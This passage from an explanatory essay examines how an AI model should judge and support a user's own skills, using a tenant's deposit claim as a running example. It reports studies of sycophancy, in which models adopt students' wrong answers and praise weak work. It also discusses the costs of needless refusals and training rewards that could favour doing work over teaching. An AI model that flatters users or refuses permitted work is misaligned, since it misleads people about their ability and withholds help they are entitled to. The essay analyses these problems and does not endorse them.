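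Estimates from conversations can also be very inaccurate. *ExPerT* (2026) tested a method that judged people's expertise from their whole session, and its estimates were off by an average of 1.3 points on a five-point scale. If users were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing the middle would be off by only 1.2. *ExPerT* measured these errors against users' own ratings of their expertise, so even a method that matched the ratings perfectly would repeat any mistakes users made about themselves.

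### How flattery affects the estimate

An assistant may have a reasonable estimate of what Ana can do and still tell her something more pleasant. In *Check My Work?* (2025), five models answered questions from simulated students who mentioned an answer they thought might be right. The models were more likely to answer correctly when the student had mentioned the correct answer, and much less likely when the student had mentioned a wrong one. Most of the effect came from models switching to the student's answer.

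When an assistant agrees with a user's mistake, it can make the record of the user's work unreliable, as well as the feedback. If Ana suggests the wrong deadline and the assistant agrees, her answer will look correct in the conversation. An assistant that later reviews the conversation to judge her ability would count that answer as a success because of its own earlier mistake.

Models also praise weak work. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback on statistics exams and found cases where the model wrote "Good work" to students whose answers were wrong. Some of this praise may be harmless encouragement, but it can distract from the correction. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) proposes ways to measure excessive praise, defined partly as praise out of proportion to the difficulty of the task or the expected competence. Deciding whether Ana has had too much praise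 therefore requires some idea of her ability, which is what the assistant was trying to find out.

Flattery can change what people believe about themselves, too. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people more likely to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence, and people saw those chatbots as unbiased. If an assistant tells Ana that she has a talent for legal writing, and she later says she is good at it, her statement adds no new evidence, and an assistant that counts it will become more confident because of its own earlier praise.

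These studies measure agreement, praise and general self-image. An assistant could praise Ana's draft too warmly and still estimate her chance of winning accurately, so the studies don't show how far flattery inflates forecasts. But praise and forecasts often come in the same reply, and Ana may pay more attention to the praise.

### Getting better evidence

The assistant would learn the most by letting Ana try before it helps. In the example above, one unaided letter would move the probability of mastery from 0.40 to either 0.75 or 0.08. She doesn't have to write the whole letter. If the hearing is the hard part, the assistant could play the judge for five minutes, ask why she is owed the money, and correct her only at the end.

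Asking Ana for an unaided attempt has drawbacks. She may want help with a letter and not want to be tested, and in the economics trial described earlier, students who had to read alone before using an AI tutor learned less than those who could use it throughout. The request makes most sense when the result would change the advice, for example if she is about to pay a filing fee and will have to speak for herself in court.

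The assistant also can't see whether she worked alone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she used another chatbot, and that the guess and slip rates in that case are the same as for assisted work. A good letter would then raise the probability of mastery to 0.62 instead of 0.75. Asking her to explain a choice she made in the letter would help the assistant tell the two cases apart.

If Ana is stuck, the assistant can give a hint before it gives an answer, like the examiners who scored children by the number of hints they needed. If a small hint raises the guess rate to 0.4 and lowers the slip rate to 0.05, success would raise the probability of mastery to 0.61, compared with 0.44 after extensive help. The assistant gets evidence about Ana's ability while still helping her, but it has to remember which hints it gave.

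For many requests, the best question is whether the user will have the assistant's help during the attempt itself. If Ana can use the assistant at the hearing, her unaided ability matters much less, and her record of assisted work becomes more relevant. The review of doctors' self-assessment similarly argues that looking things up during a self-assessment does little harm if the same sources will be available at work. People should therefore judge themselves with the resources they will have.

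Asking Ana about the court's rules is better than asking about her intentions. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people predicted they would use AI on 33% of the tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. Ana may sincerely plan to prepare by herself and then open the assistant every evening. She is more likely to be right about whether the court allows phones, and if she doesn't know, she can find out before the hearing.

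If the assistant is still unsure, it can say why. For example, it could tell Ana, "You've written good letters with my help, but I haven't seen you argue the case without it." This is more useful to her than a percentage, and it shows her what she could try next. Like any forecast, though, it may change how hard she prepares.

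## Rules and training objectives for deciding how much to help

When Ana asks for a letter demanding her deposit back, the assistant could write it, teach her to write it, or ask which she would prefer. Its developer influences that choice through the rules it publishes and the behavior it rewards in training.

### What the published rules ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and behavior it wants. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to produce it, so Claude should normally just write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that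 support while showing that it cares about them having other sources.

How often a person relies on the AI also matters. In its research on how conversations can disempower people, Anthropic distinguishes a person who asks "should I send this now?" from one who hands over every decision. It treats dependency as something that can worsen other problems, such as a model distorting someone's picture of reality.

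OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganized it around five values, which it lists in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Another part of the Model Spec keeps this from being an instruction to teach everyone. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it and help them think it over. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

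Both documents describe the companies' aims. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Applying the rules to Ana

If the court will decide Ana's claim from documents and she just wants her money back, both sets of rules favor writing the letter. If she says she hopes to advise other tenants, both favor helping her learn.

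Suppose instead that Ana has said nothing about learning and doesn't know that the court bans phones at the hearing. Claude could reasonably infer that relying on it for everything isn't in her interest, but the constitution doesn't specify what Claude should do about it. Claude could write the letter and warn her about the hearing, or it could give her only hints. The OpenAI passage favors the warning, because Ana can then decide for herself. Anthropic's rules probably do too, since they also tell Claude to avoid paternalism.

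Askell and colleagues suggest imagining the same message coming from 1,000 different users, because Claude's way of responding is more like a policy than a single choice. Most people who ask for a deposit letter probably just want the letter, so making all of them work through hints would be a bad policy. A better one is to write the letter and ask whether they will have to speak at a hearing. The question takes most of them a few seconds to answer, and it could matter a great deal to the rest.

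The rules give less guidance when Ana's own wishes conflict. On Monday she asks for only hints because she wants to be ready for court. On Thursday, tired and with a form due at midnight, she tells the assistant to just fill it in. Monday's request is arguably the more reflective one, which favors it if reflection is what counts. But refusing on Thursday would mean overruling an adult about her own paperwork, and she may have reflected on Thursday's request too. The assistant can fill in the form and offer to go back to hints the next day, but this doesn't resolve the conflict if she makes the same request every evening.

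Reflection also requires facts that nobody in the conversation has. Ana might happily let the assistant do everything if her chance of succeeding alone stayed at 30%, but object if she knew it would fall to 22%. Neither she nor the assistant can observe those numbers, and neither company's rule specifies how to weigh them, for example how many percentage points of unaided ability are worth giving up for ten free evenings.

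### The "available anyway" argument

Suppose Ana asks for her landlord's home address to serve the court papers. The address is in a public register. An angry tenant who wants to confront the landlord could send the same message.

A common argument for answering is that an answer is only as harmful as the difference it makes. If the angry tenant could look up the address anyway, the assistant's answer makes hardly any difference, so there is little reason to refuse.

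Askell and colleagues give this argument some weight. They list counterfactual impact among the factors that affect how seriously Claude should take a potential harm, with freely available information as the example. Other factors include how severe and widespread the harm would be, and whether Claude would cause it directly. They apply these factors to a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people asking are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer.

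They want the AI to hesitate more over a request for step-by-step instructions for making such gases. They write that providing these without hesitation "isn't in line with its character", even if the user could find them elsewhere. This reason applies whether or not the answer changes what happens. Someone who thinks only consequences matter will find it unsatisfying, but it means the AI can refuse without estimating what the user would otherwise find.

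That estimate is the argument's first weakness, because information can be available to people who can't use it. The novices in the computer-based biology study all had internet access, but they did far better when they also had AI. The assistant would need to know what this user could do without its help, and a conversation rarely shows that.

The argument also leaves out effort. Suppose finding the landlord's address in the register takes an afternoon, and only 5 of 100 angry tenants would still want it by the end. An assistant that answers at once gives the address to all 100 while they are still angry. Although the address was available to everyone, the answer makes a large difference to the 95 who would have lost interest by the end of the search.

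If every provider reasons the same way, each can point to the others and conclude that its own answer adds nothing, as with the moving baselines in company safety frameworks. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, but it would be absurd to say that neither person did anything wrong. Parfit proposed considering what people do together as well as what each does alone.

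The thousand-users exercise covers everyone who might send a message to Claude, but not every assistant that might receive it. A developer could extend it by asking what would happen if all assistants followed its policy. The objection is that other assistants won't follow it, so a lone refusal may only inconvenience honest users. This objection is strong when a user asks for an address in a register, but weaker where a few companies control the best models and could agree on a common standard.

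### What needless refusals cost

Askell and colleagues argue against excessive caution on the grounds that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. It can keep people from getting information or important resources, prevent work with legitimate uses, and undermine the case that safe AI can be useful. But they also say some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others.

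The "available anyway" argument, which people often combine with this reply, supports it less than it seems to, because easy availability reduces the harm of refusing as well as the harm of answering. If the register gives out addresses in a minute, a refusal delays both the angry tenant and Ana by only a minute. If both harms fall by 90%, the balance between them stays the same and the decision matters less.

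Information being available elsewhere favors answering only if it reduces the harm of answering more than the benefit. This can happen when people who intend harm are more persistent than everyone else. A determined attacker will search for a week, while a worried parent gives up after ten minutes, so a refusal mainly affects the parent. In Ana's case, a refusal would mainly affect the angry tenants, because most of them will calm down before they find the address, while Ana needs it for her claim and will spend the afternoon getting it.

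The assistant can also give partial help by explaining how to use the register and what the court accepts as proof that the papers reached the landlord. This gives Ana most of what she needs, but an angry tenant would still have to spend the afternoon searching the register.

### Rewarding what a person can do

Rules like these leave a lot to the model's judgment. Some researchers have instead tried to define helpfulness mathematically, so that they can train an assistant to increase it. One candidate is *empowerment*, the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later:

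empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the person's action and S′ is the later state of the world. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about the outcome are removed, on average, by knowing the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the person could use to choose among the available actions. Someone in a room with four unlocked doors, each leading to a different place, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four doors open onto the same corridor, she has none, because her choice of door doesn't affect where she ends up.

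Suppose Ana can either bring her claim or drop it, and the outcome is whether she gets her deposit back. She gets it back with probability p if she brings the claim and never if she drops it. Her empowerment is log₂(1 + p(1 − p)^((1 − p)/p)), which is 0 when she is sure to lose and 1 bit when she is sure to win.

| Ana's situation | Chance of winning | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no earlier help | 30% | 0.18 bits |
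| With the assistant | 75% | 0.56 bits |
| Alone, after a month of having the work done for her | 22% | 0.13 bits |
| Alone, after a month of hints | 55% | 0.36 bits |

This measure is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to know what Ana wants. It can increase her control and leave the goal to her, which avoids the risk of guessing her goal and working towards the wrong one. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues tested this idea against assistants that infer goals. In a simple grid world, their assistant could free a person trapped by blocks even without a correct list of places the person might want to go. They also used a stand-in for empowerment that takes less computation to help people land a simulated spacecraft, which improved their landings.

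Empowerment is hard to calculate exactly when there are many possible states. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues estimated a similar quantity by learning which future states tend to follow a person's actions. Their assistant did better than earlier ones in grid worlds with obstacles, and the method also worked in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game where players prepare meals together. The assistant helped simulated partners, so these results don't show what happens to a person who gets used to the help.

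*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. It uses empowerment as a substitute for the programmer's goals, which the assistant can't observe. A language model measures how predictable the next stretch of code is, and the assistant is trained to write the predictable part and stop where the code becomes hard to predict, because the programmer probably has a real decision to make there. In a study with 18 people, 14 preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them.

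Applied to Ana's letter, this method would have the assistant fill in the standard wording and stop where she has to decide how much to claim or whether to offer a settlement. This protects her decisions but does less to protect her skills, because text that is predictable to a language model isn't necessarily easy for her. The standard legal wording may be what she needs to understand before the hearing, and the assistant would write it for her every time.

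Empowerment also depends on which outcomes the designer distinguishes. If the outcomes in Ana's case include whether she has paid a filing fee, then bringing the claim and dropping it always lead to different outcomes. Her empowerment is a full bit even if she is certain to lose, and the assistant can't raise it. Control over what happens is useful to her only if she might want some of the outcomes.

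### Comparing the AI on with the AI off

The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a more modest standard called *non-obstruction*. An AI meets it, for a given set of goals, if people would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off, whichever of those goals they had. For each goal g in the set,

V_on(g) ≥ V_off(g),

where V is how well people would do if they pursued g. Turner used the idea to explain why designers want an AI that people can correct. If they can stop it whenever it does something they don't like, it is unlikely to get in the way of whatever they want.

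The figures below are for Ana after a month with the assistant. The last row is new and also invented.

| What Ana might want | Assistant never on | It does the work | It gives only hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win with its help at the hearing | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| To win a later claim by herself | 30% | 22% | 55% |
| To file her papers tonight | 40% | 95% | 60% |

Doing all the work obstructs Ana if the set of goals includes managing by herself later, but passes if it doesn't, so someone has to decide in advance which goals count. Giving only hints passes in every row, even though it leaves Ana much less likely to file tonight than she could be. An assistant that never replied would also pass, since it would leave everything as it was. Non-obstruction is a minimum standard, so it doesn't identify the best of several acceptable kinds of help.

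The values also depend on what Ana would do to pursue each goal, including her mistakes. Predicting this for goals she doesn't have is at least as hard as predicting it for the goal she has.

### How unaided ability can fall while the score rises

Empowerment and non-obstruction can both miss a loss of skill if researchers calculate them with the assistant present. In the empowerment table, Ana has 0.56 bits with the assistant at the hearing. If her chance of success there is 75% however she spent the month, she gets the same score whether the assistant gave her hints or did everything for her. Without the assistant, she would have 0.36 bits after the month of hints and 0.13 after the month of having everything done for her. Training on the score with the assistant present doesn't reward the assistant for giving hints instead of doing the work, and if doing the work is also faster, any reward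 for speed will favor doing it for her.

Non-obstruction depends heavily on what "off" means. Turner compares against a world where people never had the AI, and Ana's 22% is worse than the 30% she would have had there. If a developer instead compared against switching the assistant off today, it would compare Ana's 75% with the assistant to her 22% without it, and her loss of skill would make the assistant look better, as it does with uplift.

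In the 2025 study, the programmers' preference for the assistant and their higher acceptance rate were both measured while they had the assistant. The withdrawal experiments found that such measurements can look good even when people do worse alone. This doesn't show that assistants trained for empowerment weaken people, and the programmers may have learned a lot by making more of the decisions themselves.

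### Scoring people after the help has gone

The direct remedy is to include the user's unaided ability in the assistant's score. A developer could score the assistant on Ana's overall chance of winning, allowing for the probability w that she will have to work without it. A month of hints leaves her solo chance of winning 33 points higher than a month of having the work done for her. That difference counts only if she loses the assistant, so hints add 33w points to her overall chance. But hints also take more of her time. If she values the extra evenings as much as 10 points of her chance of winning, hints are worth it only when w is above about 0.3.

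A developer that used one value of w for everyone would get many cases wrong. With a high value, the assistant would give lessons to people who asked for a letter, while a low value would make it fail to teach people who have an exam next week.

Measuring what people can do alone is also difficult, because someone has to work without the assistant, and many people in the programming trials refused to. Simulated learners are easier to test, but language models playing that role tend to show knowledge that real learners would lack. A developer could ask volunteers to do a small share of their tasks alone, though volunteers may be unusually keen to learn. If the solo test came straight after the help, the assistant could also raise its score by drilling people on facts they would forget within a week.

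A weaker rule would penalize the assistant only if it left people less able than they were at the start. It would penalize the fall from 30% to 22%, but wouldn't reward the assistant for pushing lessons on Ana. The rule is still too strict for some skills. Many people would gladly get worse at formatting references if they never had to do it again, but an assistant that followed the rule would keep making them practise.

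A deeper objection to training for someone's future ability is that it gives the assistant a goal for Ana that she didn't choose. OpenAI said in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow instructions within set limits, partly out of respect for people's autonomy. An assistant that earned more reward when Ana learned would have a reason to steer her towards lessons, and could present this preference as concern for her.

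Letting Ana choose avoids this, but people don't always choose well when they are tired or in a hurry. The choice is easier if she chooses for each part of the task separately. Ana could have the assistant complete the forms, which she will never need to do alone, and ask it to make her argue the case aloud without prompting. She would then spend her evenings only on the argument, which she will have to make alone in court. A developer could score the assistant the same way, by whether the forms were right and how well she argued without help.
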